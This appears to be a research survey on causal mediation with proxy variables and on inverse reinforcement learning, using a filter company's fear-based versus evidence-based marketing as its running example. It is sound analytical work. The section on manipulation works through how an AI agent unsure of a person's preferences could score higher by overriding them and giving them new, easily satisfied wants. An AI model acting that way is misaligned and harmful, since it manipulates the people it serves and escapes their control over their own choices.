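Suppose everyone who accepts the result becomes anxious, and either belief or anxiety is enough to make a person buy. If people had the belief they would form under the new message and the anxiety they would feel under the old one, two thirds of the steady audience and all of the volatile audience would buy. Under the old message, a third of each audience buys, so the permitted effect is 33 percentage points in the steady audience and 67 in the volatile one. Even an experimenter who could set the message, the belief and the anxiety at will would see identical results from both audiences.

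Further assumptions can resolve the ambiguity. If we assume the new message never makes anyone reject a result they would otherwise have accepted, the audience must be the steady one. Avin and colleagues also note that the difficulty disappears in linear models, where the effects of belief and anxiety add together.

Another option is to change the question and estimate *interventional* effects, which are defined by replacing each person's own anxiety under the old message with a random draw from the anxiety levels found under that message. In the example, 78% would buy in either audience, because a person fails to buy only if they reject the result (one in three) and draw calm (two in three). Experiments can measure this quantity. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) recommends effects of this kind for policy questions, such as what would happen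 if someone could change how common a mediating state is. But the direct and indirect parts may not add up to the total effect, and 78% is the wrong answer to the original question for both audiences. Wu, Bai and Cui warn in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) that independent draws remove the dependence between a single person's states.

The obstacle also disappears if the company forbids fewer paths. It could allow people to become anxious because the evidence convinced them, and forbid only the direct arrow from message to anxiety, which represents anxiety that does not come from belief. Every path from belief to the purchase is then permitted, so belief is no longer a recanting witness. The effect is identifiable if there is no hidden confounding. Any path-specific objective requires a moral choice about which paths to forbid, and that choice affects whether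 anyone can measure the effect.

With that choice, the company does not need to observe anxiety, because it can apply the mediation formula with belief as the mediator. Any effect that begins with a change of belief counts as the effect through evidence, and the rest counts as alarm, provided the message affects purchases in no other way. However, this works only if anxiety does not influence belief. The experiments of Schwarz and Clore suggest that feelings shape judgments, and if the anxiety caused by an ominous picture persuades people that their water is unsafe, anxiety becomes the recanting witness instead.

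### Replacing the mediator with two proxies

So far the company has been able to see the mediator, but in practice it would have only proxies. In the second trial, let W record whether a person's reply sounds worried, and let Z record whether the person later mentions sleeping badly. Among anxious people, 80% send worried replies and 90% mention bad sleep, compared with 10% and 20% of calm people. The company doesn't know these four figures, because it can't see who is anxious.

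Ghassami and colleagues prove that two proxies can be enough. Their theorem keeps all the assumptions of the mediation formula and adds the following:

- **Z has no separate connection with the purchase.** Among people who saw the same message and are equally anxious, those with Z = 1 and Z = 0 buy at the same rate.
- **W depends on anxiety alone.** Among equally anxious people, W is unrelated to the message and to Z.
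- **Completeness.** Z varies enough to reflect every difference in the mediator. When both are yes-or-no variables, this means that the share of anxious people differs between those with Z = 1 and those with Z = 0.
- **A bridge function exists.** Some function of W has the same average as the purchase rate at every value of Z, among people who saw the new message.

The company starts with what it can see under the new message.

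| People who saw the new message | Share of the group | Worried reply (W = 1) | Buy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mention bad sleep (Z = 1) | 69% | 73.9% | 84.8% |
| Do not mention it (Z = 0) | 31% | 25.8% | 43.5% |

It then looks for two numbers, h(1) for a worried reply and h(0) for any other, that reproduce the purchase rate in both rows:

- 0.739 × h(1) + 0.261 × h(0) = 0.848
- 0.258 × h(1) + 0.742 × h(0) = 0.435

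The solution, called the bridge function, is about h(1) = 1.071 and h(0) = 0.214. These values are not probabilities, and h(1) is greater than 1 because the function corrects for the errors in W. Since the two rows contain different proportions of anxious people, values that fit both rows must also fit anxious and calm people separately. The average of h is 0.8 × 1.071 + 0.2 × 0.214 ≈ 0.9 for anxious people and 0.1 × 1.071 + 0.9 × 0.214 ≈ 0.3 for calm people. These averages match the true purchase rates, although the company never saw anyone's anxiety.

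Because W depends on anxiety alone, we can apply the same numbers to replies to the old message, 24% of which sound worried. The numbers then average 0.24 × 1.071 + 0.76 × 0.214 = 0.42. The mediation formula gave the same rate when anxiety was visible, so the effect through anxiety is again 72 − 42 = 30 points.

If the company had treated a worried reply as anxiety, it would have entered purchase rates of 87.0% and 50.5% into the mediation formula and gotten an average of 59%. It would then have estimated the effect through anxiety at 13 points. An agent credited only for sales that avoid anxiety would have received 17 points too much credit.

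Ghassami and colleagues derive a second method, which weights each person who saw the new message according to Z, so that the group's replies resemble the replies to the old message. Here the weight is about 3.35 for people who do not mention bad sleep and −0.05 for those who do, and the weighted purchase rate is again 42%. The two methods need slightly different versions of completeness. Ghassami and colleagues combine the methods into an estimator that can remain accurate in large samples even if the analyst has misjudged some of its components.

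### Testing the conditions on a conversation

Suppose W and Z come from a conversation between a customer and a sales agent. The condition on W fails if customers repeat the agent's words, as when a calm customer writes "that does sound scary" because the message said "scary". Suppose this repetition happens only with the new message, and raises the share of worried replies to it from 10% to 40% among calm customers and from 80% to 90% among anxious ones. The bridge values become 1.02 and −0.18, and the estimated effect through anxiety is 61 points, although the true effect through anxiety is still 30 and the total effect is 47.

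The theorem allows Z to depend on the message, but Z can still be a problem if it echoes the message's words. People who repeat those words have probably read the message closely, and close readers may be more likely to buy at any level of anxiety. Z would then be connected to the purchase separately from anxiety. The same problem arises if the customer's words reveal belief. "I had no idea there was this much lead" may come from someone anxious, but it also shows that the person accepts the evidence, which can lead to a purchase without any anxiety.

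W and Z must also be unrelated among equally anxious people. Two remarks by the same customer may violate this condition, because a customer who complains about everything may sound worried in both. Two computer programs that score the same sentence for fear are likely to share errors, for instance if neither recognizes sarcasm. A second score that shares the first one's errors doesn't meet the condition for an additional proxy.

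Completeness is harder to satisfy when the mediator is more detailed. Wu and colleagues' rule of thumb for variables with a limited number of values is that each proxy must have at least as many values as the hidden variable. If people can be calm, uneasy or terrified, two yes-or-no proxies are not enough.

Even perfect proxies for anxiety would not help if belief contributes to anxiety. The theorem still assumes that nothing hidden affects both the mediator and the purchase, but a belief changed by the message affects both. The company could instead use proxies for belief and allow anxiety that follows from evidence.

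Wu and colleagues study a related case, in which belief is hidden but has two proxies and anxiety is visible. They can identify the effect of the direct path message → anxiety → purchase, even if the message also affects purchases by another route, such as a discount, and even if something hidden affects both belief and the purchase. But they do not separate the two paths that go through belief. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) also leaves out every path through the recanting witness, and uses its two proxies to correct for hidden common causes.

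### One proxy, or very many

A company would often have only one usable proxy. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows what can be learned from W alone. The method does not require completeness, but it assumes that a nonnegative bridge function exists, an assumption that holds in the second trial.

For each kind of reply, the analyst divides its share under the old message by its share under the new one. For worried replies this is 24% / 59%, or about 0.41, and for other replies it is 76% / 41%, or about 1.85. Multiplying the purchase rate of 72% by these ratios gives limits of 29% and 133% for the average of Y(new, A(old)). A purchase rate cannot exceed 100%, so the range is 29% to 100%, and the effect through anxiety is between −28 and 43 points. In this example, the analyst cannot tell from a single proxy that is right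 in 80% of anxious people and 90% of calm ones whether anxiety increased or reduced sales. If the analyst has several such proxies, each gives a range, and the true value must lie where the ranges overlap.

An AI agent that reads long conversations might have thousands of weak proxies. *Causal Mediation Analysis with High-Dimensional Surrogates* (Yadav, Bo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this situation with a factor model, in which a few hidden variables produce the variation shared by many noisy measurements. Combining the measurements averages out much of the noise peculiar to each. The effects are generally not identifiable from a fixed number of measurements without strong further restrictions, such as the independence conditions of the two-proxy theorem, but the error shrinks toward zero as the number of measurements grows.

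The method assumes that the equations are linear, that each hidden variable influences many of the measurements, and that no other hidden variable affects both the mediator and the outcome. A thousand measurements of wording would not remove an error they all share, because the analysis would treat that error as part of the mediator.

### What to call the recovered variable

The worked example remains correct if we replace "anxious" with "accepts the laboratory result". The proxies, the bridge values and the effect of 30 points stay the same, but we would now describe the effect as running through inference rather than affect. The theorem applies to any hidden variable that satisfies its conditions, and the analyst names that variable by deciding what W and Z are proxies of.

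That decision may be wrong. In *Causal Inference with Latent Variables*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2024) warn that proxies can contain unwanted components that ruin an estimate if analysts ignore them. Customers who pay close attention to a message may write longer and livelier replies, mention it again later and buy more often. A company trying to measure anxiety could then recover attention instead.

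Yadav and colleagues face the same difficulty when they apply their method to whether depressive symptoms impair cognition through oxidative stress, a kind of chemical damage in cells. The molecules responsible are too reactive and short-lived to measure easily, so the researchers use data on chemical marks at hundreds of thousands of DNA sites. The calculation can estimate an effect through the process that these marks have in common, but researchers need separate biological evidence about what alters the marks to identify that process as oxidative stress.

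Recovery is harder with more than one hidden variable. Suppose the worry and the belief in customers' replies come from two factors. In a linear model, we can replace these factors with any two independent mixtures of them, such as their sum and difference, and fit the data equally well. The total effect through both factors stays the same, but each factor's share depends on which pair we choose. The company could therefore learn that 30 points passed through customers' state of mind, but not how many of those points passed through belief.

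To choose between the names, the company needs evidence from outside the calculation. For example, it could use a procedure already known to calm people without changing their beliefs, and see whether the recovered variable falls.

### From the average to a single buyer

Suppose the company has the right name and the right average, and knows for certain that a particular buyer was anxious after seeing the new message. The message caused the purchase through anxiety only if this buyer would have stayed calm under the old message and would not have bought if calm.

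The trial gives a range for the probability of each. Under the old message 20% of people are anxious, and under the new one 70% are, so between 71% and 100% of those anxious under the new message would have been calm under the old one. The purchase rate is 90% when people are anxious and 30% when they are calm, so between 67% and 78% of those who would buy if anxious would not buy if calm. If the background factors behind anxiety and purchases are independent, we can multiply these figures. The probability that the new message led to this purchase through anxiety is then between 48% and 78%, so the company cannot tell whether it is more likely than not.

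## Proofs that behavior does not separate rationality from preference

In the examples so far, the filter company had purchase rates under a few messages and some error-prone signs of anxiety. Two theoretical results, one from AI safety and one from 1970s psychology, limit how much more it could learn by watching its customers for years, under every kind of message, price and mood. In both, behavior depends on two hidden factors, and an observer who is wrong about one can still fit the data by making a compensating error about the other.

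### Planners and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer what people want from what they do. Researchers represent a person's wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the person's behavior as a policy, which specifies the action they take in each situation. To infer the reward function from the policy, researchers must assume something about how well people pursue what they want. They usually assume that people choose the best action, or come close to it with random errors.

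Even then, behavior does not fully determine the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that, for a nearly optimal person observed in one environment, behavior determines the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential". This potential works like a bonus that is added when the person enters a situation and subtracted when they leave it, so it doesn't change their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if the observed environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, the learned reward will also work in new environments, even if the observer never determines it completely.

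In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop the assumption that people are nearly optimal. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that maps any reward function to a policy. The planner therefore contains all the person's biases and limitations as well as their rationality. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. To set aside questions of sample size, they assume the observer already knows the whole policy and can therefore predict everything the person will do.

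Their first theorem has two halves:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

The first half holds because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns π. Behavior alone therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only planners that could never produce π.

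### One customer and two actions

Dana, a customer of the filter company, does not buy after the old message but buys after the new one. The new message may have given her a good reason to want a filter, or it may have frightened her into a purchase she did not want. Armstrong and Mindermann add three "degenerate" pairs, which they can construct for any policy, and all five explanations predict the same behavior.

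| Planner | Rewards after the old message (buy / not buy) | Rewards after the new message (buy / not buy) | How the planner chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | −0.2 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 | Takes the higher reward |
| Easily frightened | −0.2 / 0 | −0.2 / 0 | Takes the higher reward when calm and the lower one when frightened |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Ignores rewards and follows Dana's policy |
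| Greedy | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | Takes the higher immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | 0 / −1 | −1 / 0 | Takes the lower immediate reward |

The explanations imply different ways to treat Dana well. An AI assistant that wants to serve her should show her the new message if her planner is sound and keep it from her if she is easily frightened. If the indifferent pair is right, nothing that happens to Dana matters to her. Under the greedy pair, she gets a point for whatever she does, so no advertisement could lead her astray. Under the anti-greedy pair, she always does the worst possible thing, so the assistant should stop her whenever she tries to buy a filter.

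Armstrong and Mindermann measure the stakes by the assistant's regret under the person's true reward function. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. They take this bound from earlier work by Tom Everitt and others on corrupted reward signals. It holds because a policy's value under −R is the negative of its value under R. The policy's regrets under R and −R therefore add up to the difference between the highest and lowest values any policy can have under R, so at least one of the two regrets is at least half that difference.

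For a single choice of whether to install a filter, with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. The assistant can limit its expected regret to 1 by tossing a coin. Without assumptions about Dana's planner, no analysis of her behavior can guarantee a lower expected regret.

### Whether simplicity can choose between the pairs

Scientists usually reject contrived hypotheses using Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule does not rule out the degenerate pairs, although the pairs look contrived. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

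The degenerate pairs are almost as simple as any compatible pair can be. Adding a short instruction to a program for any compatible pair, telling it to apply the planner to the reward function, produces the policy. A few more short instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, one instruction defines a reward function that gives a point to any action that agrees with the policy, and another defines a planner that picks the action with the most points. The same reasoning applies to reversed preferences. If (p, R) is compatible with the policy, then so is the pair with reward function −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying p. The second pair needs only a few more symbols, so simplicity is little help in telling what a person wants from the exact opposite.

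Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem, because the indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would not exclude a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that any pair most people would find reasonable is considerably more complex, and they offer three kinds of support. First, a reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include the size of this effect for every product and person.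 Second, judgments of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behavior in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behavior without finding one.

None of this proves the conjecture. The reasonable pair may be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the policy, since human behavior is complex too. If Dana's brain produces her behavior by combining wants with imperfect planning, the shortest program for her policy might do the same. The degenerate pairs, which are built from the policy, would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one. The first step of the argument allows this, because it shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity.

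The same reasoning may also imply that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature, a conclusion few physicists would accept. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with a law that lists every event, and this law would be almost as short as the shortest description of that history.

But the comparison with physics has limits. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the Armstrong and Mindermann result, points out that if two physical theories make identical predictions, which one we use makes no practical difference. Two accounts of Dana's preferences can also make identical predictions, but an assistant that acts on the wrong one will harm her.

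The effect of a small difference in length depends on how the observer uses it. In the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a pair that is ten bits shorter than its rival starts out about a thousand times more probable. That could be enough to favor Dana's real preferences over their opposite. But the observer could never check this advantage against her behavior, and translating both pairs into another reasonable programming language might reverse it. The case against using simplicity to choose between pairs is therefore incomplete, although the theorem that any reward fits any policy still holds.

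### Manipulation defined by regret

Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then naively conclude from the resulting purchases that people like the products. In an appendix, they describe this mistake using planner-reward pairs. A person's policy covers all situations, including those where someone has manipulated them, so manipulation changes neither the planner p nor the reward R. It moves the person into a situation where their fixed policy serves R badly.

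To model this, they let an agent either leave a person alone or override the person's behavior. A person left alone acts rationally on their original reward function. After an override, the person does whatever would maximize a second reward function, which the agent chooses. Three accounts fit the behavior:

- The person is rational throughout and really does have the second set of wants after the override.
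- The override disabled the person's rationality but happened to make them do exactly what they now want.
- The person still has the original wants, and the override forces them to act against these.

If a scare campaign leads Dana to buy a filter every month, the company will prefer the first account, and her purchases can't disprove it.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that, given a compatible pair, an action overrides the reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their policy has high regret. They admit that this definition has no natural zero point, since an agent that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding them. They add that the formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

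An agent that is unsure what a person wants may also have an incentive to override them. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that Dana's original wants are her real ones, and satisfying them would score at most 10 points. It can instead give her new wants that are very easy to satisfy. Doing so would score 100 points if the new wants count as her real ones and 9.5 points if the original ones do. The agent expects 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4 points, from overriding her, which is more than it expects from leaving her alone.

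Regret depends on the outcome for a person, not on how the agent brought it about. A terrifying lie that makes Dana buy a filter she needs causes no regret, so it does not count as an override. Accurate evidence counts as an override if it leads her, through some bias of her own, to a bad purchase. Even an observer who knew Dana's reward function could therefore apply the definition without learning whether evidence or fear persuaded her.

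### Anderson's argument about mental images

Psychologists had met a similar problem forty years earlier, in a dispute over whether people store what they imagine in a picture-like format or as propositions, which are abstract statements about the parts of a thing and how they are related. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that no behavioral experiment could settle the dispute, because an experiment can only test a representation together with the processes that use it.

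Anderson divides thinking into three kinds of process. Encoding (E) turns a stimulus into an internal representation, transformation (T) turns one representation into another, and decoding (D) turns a representation into a response. Now take a rival theory with a different kind of representation, and suppose that a function f translates each representation in the first theory into a different one in the rival theory, with a computable way back, f⁻¹. The rival theory can then use these processes:

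- transformation: translate back with f⁻¹, apply T, and translate forward with f
- decoding: translate back with f⁻¹ and apply D

If both theories encode each stimulus in corresponding ways, their later steps will also correspond, and they will predict the same responses. They will also predict the same response times if each step in the rival theory takes as long as its counterpart. Because the rival theory requires translations, Anderson may have to assume that its computations are faster.

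Anderson compares two explanations of an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty cells, turns it a little at a time until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In the propositional theory, the mind holds a list of the letter's lines and angles, including one number for its orientation, and changes that number a little at a time. Anderson considers changing the number gradually no more arbitrary than turning the picture gradually.

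Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replies that Anderson's theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. Hayes-Roth disputes the claim that behavior cannot distinguish the models and the assumption that an invertible function connects their states. Hayes-Roth also argues that a propositional model is not equally credible just because it *can* be made to fit the evidence for images, that propositional descriptions are not especially parsimonious, and that image models can be useful for research before they are fully specified. According to Hayes-Roth, differences in representation can change performance qualitatively, and analog image models appear to differ from their rivals in this way.

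The objection about the invertible function matters most for persuasion. After a frightening message, Dana can later say how much lead the laboratory found and whether the result applies to her town only if she stored the evidence and not just a sense of danger. No function can recover these details from a sense of danger alone, so her behavior can refute the theory that she retained nothing else. But someone who believes that fear caused her purchase can accept that she also stored the evidence and still maintain that it played no part in her decision to buy.

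Anderson accepted that considerations other than fit to behavior might narrow the choice. For instance, it would count against a theory if it could mimic its rival only by assuming that the mind works more slowly than it could. Anderson thought such arguments might show whether people use one format or two, but not what either format is like. Similarly, the filter company might find a hidden mediator without knowing whether to call it anxiety.

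*Reinterpretation in visual imagery is possible without visual cues* reports that the imagery debate has led to a general consensus that imagery does not operate only, or necessarily, on abstract propositions. Researchers reached it partly by combining behavioral evidence with evidence from the brain. Anderson also listed as undecidable whether people process several things in sequence or in parallel. *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces* addresses this question for faces by making each of two features easy or hard to discriminate and comparing response times across the four combinations. This design avoids the mimicry that affects many simpler ones. According to *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes*, the theory behind the method also establishes how complex an experiment must be to tell such processes apart.

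Brain data alone do not remove the difficulty. *The Body of Evidence* (Hauk and Tschentscher, 2013) extends Anderson's argument to brain imaging, which also records representations and processes mixed together. Activity in a brain area may come from a later stage than the one under study, or it may contribute nothing to the result. The paper repeats a comparison with Pavlov's dog, which salivates when it hears a bell although salivating does not help it recognize the bell. To show that an area plays a causal role, researchers have to alter its activity, for example with magnetic pulses, and see whether performance changes. Even then, they may not know exactly what the area does.

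### What carries over to inference and affect

Whether these results apply to persuasion depends on what "inference" and "affect" refer to. They might only label parts of a formula that predicts purchases from messages. Suppose Dana would pay up to $10 for a filter after the old message and up to $40 after the new one. In one formula, she values safety from lead at $100 throughout, and the new message raises her estimate of the chance of lead from 10% to 40%. In another, her estimate stays at 10%, but fear raises the value she puts on safety from $100 to $400. Both formulas give $10 for the old message and $40 for the new one, so her purchases could not distinguish them at any filter price.

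We could also offer Dana a ticket that pays $100 if an independent laboratory finds lead in her water. If the message changed her estimate, she should pay up to $40 for the ticket, and if it only frightened her, she should pay up to $10. This test assumes that fear does not affect how she values the ticket. If frightened people overpay for anything connected with lead, she might pay $40 without having changed her estimate. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, a change in the assumed planner offsets a change in its inputs, so the behavior stays the same.

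The same trade-off appears in research on people who choose what to pay attention to. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes tests of whether such a person's choices are consistent with maximizing some utility minus the cost of acquiring information. If the analyst knows neither the utility nor the cost, passing the tests shows little, because arbitrary utilities and costs can satisfy them.

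Alternatively, the words might refer to physical states of Dana's brain and body that somebody could measure or alter separately. A procedure that calmed her without changing her estimate of the chance of lead would then show whether her willingness to pay $40 depended on fear. The theorem does not rule out this test, because it concerns what Dana wants, and nobody needs to know that to observe what she does when calm. Her policy already includes that behavior, and any reward function remains compatible with it. The obstacles from the previous section still apply, such as a belief that also increases anxiety.

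Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that looking inside an agent can help. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she stays in. She may want money and have estimated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that she probably will. These opposite aims lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but we would have to be sure that a variable named "card estimate" really does estimate the strength of the cards. With a human Alice, we would have to interpret brain states that have no labels.

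Anderson considers in a footnote whether processes are as hard to identify as representations. The two cases differ somewhat, because a process already specifies the kinds of input it takes and output it gives. Still, Anderson suspects considerable indeterminacy, since two different processes can produce the same behavior if the processes around them also differ. A test of whether fear drove Dana's purchase therefore depends on assumptions about how she perceives the message and turns her feelings into a decision.

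Calling a route "rational" also requires a norm. Suppose we knew that the purchase depended on Dana's fear. That fear might have been proportionate to a real danger, or it might have been a bias that the company exploited. Even with a complete description of her brain, we could not determine which without a standard for how frightened she ought to be. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without further premises.

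Identifying an influence as inference also requires a norm for what counts as evidence. A claim that Dana has read ten times may seem more credible to her than one she has read once. Whether this is inference depends on whether repetition is evidence of truth. An observer can measure how much her belief changed, but must decide separately whether repetition should have changed it.

### Assumptions that might be enough

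People often agree about each other's motives and mistakes. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would determine the rest. Stronger assumptions are risky because an agent with a wrong model of what humans want can make disastrous decisions with great confidence.

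*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the usual assumption about the planner by studying an observer who watches someone still learning what to do. The learner does not have to choose well from the start. In one version, the learner has no regret, meaning that their average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks toward zero. In the other, the learner's behavior approaches a policy that favors better actions but still makes random errors. For these settings, the paper proves either guarantees for several methods of inferring preferences or that no guarantee is possible. The learner must still improve over time, so a customer whose fear of lead never fades despite repeated clean tests might not satisfy even this weaker assumption.

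An observer may also not need a unique answer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an AI agent might take in new conditions, given every internal model of the world that fits its past behavior, rather than trying to recover the agent's actual model. The filter company could treat its customers the same way. If every account of Dana that fits her behavior and a few agreed assumptions implies that a calmer message would serve her at least as well, the company can send that message without finding out why she bought.

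## Fitting models of biased people to their choices

Because any preferences can fit a person's behavior, researchers who want to infer preferences have to assume something about the mistakes people make. Usually they list a few possible biases, work out what each would lead a person to do, and see which best fits the person's choices. This can distinguish a mistaken belief from a passing temptation, which is close to distinguishing inference from affect, but it can't identify a bias that isn't on the list.

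### A walk past a donut shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) model people who cross a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but stops on the way to eat at a donut shop. If she had wanted donuts from the start, she could have gone to an identical shop closer to her starting point. Beth starts from the same place but takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop, and reaches the cafe.

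One explanation is that both women discount the future hyperbolically, which means that a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. The constant k measures impatience. Let k be 1, a donut be worth 10 and a meal at the cafe be worth 24. At the start, the options look like this:

- the cafe, seven steps away: 24/8 = 3
- the nearer donut shop, four steps away: 10/5 = 2
- the donut shop on the route, five steps away: 10/6 ≈ 1.7

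Alice therefore heads for the cafe. But at the door of the second donut shop, a donut is worth its full 10, while the cafe, two steps further on, is worth 24/3 = 8, so she goes into the shop. Evans and colleagues call such a person Naive, because she plans as if she will rank the options later as she does now. Beth is Sophisticated and foresees the change. She knows that on the short route she would stop for a donut, which is worth 1.7 to her now, so she prefers a nine-step detour to the cafe, worth 24/10 = 2.4.

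False beliefs can explain the same walks. Alice may not have known that the nearer donut shop was open. Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop on the longer route, found it closed and settled for the cafe. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by observing more walks.

| Explanation | Change in the situation | What the person does next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice did not know about the nearer donut shop | Someone tells her about it | Goes to the nearer shop |
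| Alice prefers the donuts at the second shop | The cafe moves to a street away from that shop | Still goes to the second shop |
| Alice did not foresee the temptation | The cafe moves to a street away from that shop | Eats at the cafe |
| Beth thought the noodle shop was open | Someone tells her it has closed | Takes the short route to the cafe |
| Beth foresaw the temptation | The donut shop on the short route closes | Takes the short route to the cafe |

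Given only one walk, the method assigns probabilities to possible combinations of preferences, beliefs, levels of impatience and amounts of random error, with more weight on those that make the observed walk likely. This counts against temptation as an explanation, because it works only if preferences are finely balanced. With the numbers above, temptation explains Alice's walk only if the cafe is worth between 16 and 30. Below 16 she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and above 30 she would have walked past the second one.

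Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had twice gone straight to the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without this background. Like the model, they favored explanations based on false beliefs and simple preferences over those based on temptation.

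In the third experiment, 50 judges saw someone choose donuts twice and the cafe once, taking Beth's detour. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the cafe, and 54% of the judges agreed. A model without time inconsistency would infer a preference for donuts and treat the detour as an error. The human result is weak support because the paper's reported 95% margin of 7 percentage points includes an even split. If each judge gave one answer, 7 points is only the standard error, and the 95% margin is wider.

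In these experiments, the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's. The experiments cannot establish whether the model or the people are correct, because Alice and Beth are drawn characters with no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgment.

This model separates temptation from preference by assuming that temptation depends only on delay. We could test that assumption by watching Alice at the same door on different days. If she goes in when she can smell the donuts and walks on when she can't, something other than delay is affecting her choice. An observer who had left smell out of the model would misjudge her impatience.

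Even a model with the right form of discounting may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of buying a gym membership (worth −1), exercising (−16) and getting the benefits (30), each one step apart. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 in advance. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person goes home without exercising.

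A Sophisticated person foresees this and never buys the membership, and neither does someone who values the benefits at only 10. Yet without discounting, exercise would leave the first person 13 points better off and the second 7 points worse off. Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount in any way other than by a constant percentage per step, even unlimited observation does not generally reveal enough about their preferences to identify the best policy. Evans and colleagues' method would still assign probabilities to the two cases, but these would come from its starting assumptions.

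### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to model people without listing their biases in advance. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, which takes a map and a set of rewards and predicts where a person will go. They could then search for the rewards that best explain a person's route.

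This also needs assumptions, because without them the theorem that any reward fits any behavior would apply. The first is that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. Under that assumption alone, the person could still be perfectly efficient at getting the opposite of what they want. Shah and colleagues therefore also assume either that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, they first train the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjust it to fit the person.

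They tested both versions on simulated walkers in 14-by-14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some walkers were optimal, some were Naive or Sophisticated discounters, and some could see only nearby rewards. Others were overconfident or underconfident about where a step would take them. A second set of six had the same traits but also made random errors. They scored each version by the reward an assistant would earn by planning with the inferred preferences, as a share of the maximum.

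| Assumption about the planner | Six walkers without random errors | Six walkers with random errors | All twelve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Optimal with random errors | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Optimal, with exact calculation instead of a network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the bias gave the best averages, but for walkers that made no random errors it did no better than assuming they were optimal. Its main advantage was that it didn't require knowing in advance whether a walker made random errors. Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning. That holds for the walkers that made no random errors, where exact calculation was about nine points better even though most of them were biased. For walkers that did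 make random errors, exact calculation with the wrong assumption was far worse.

The most instructive result for persuasion came from leaving out the near-optimal start. Without it, the network predicted an optimal walker's moves in new grids more accurately, with 72% correct instead of 64%, but the preferences it inferred earned only 2.6% of the possible reward. An agent could likewise get better at predicting who will buy a filter while getting worse at explaining why they buy it.

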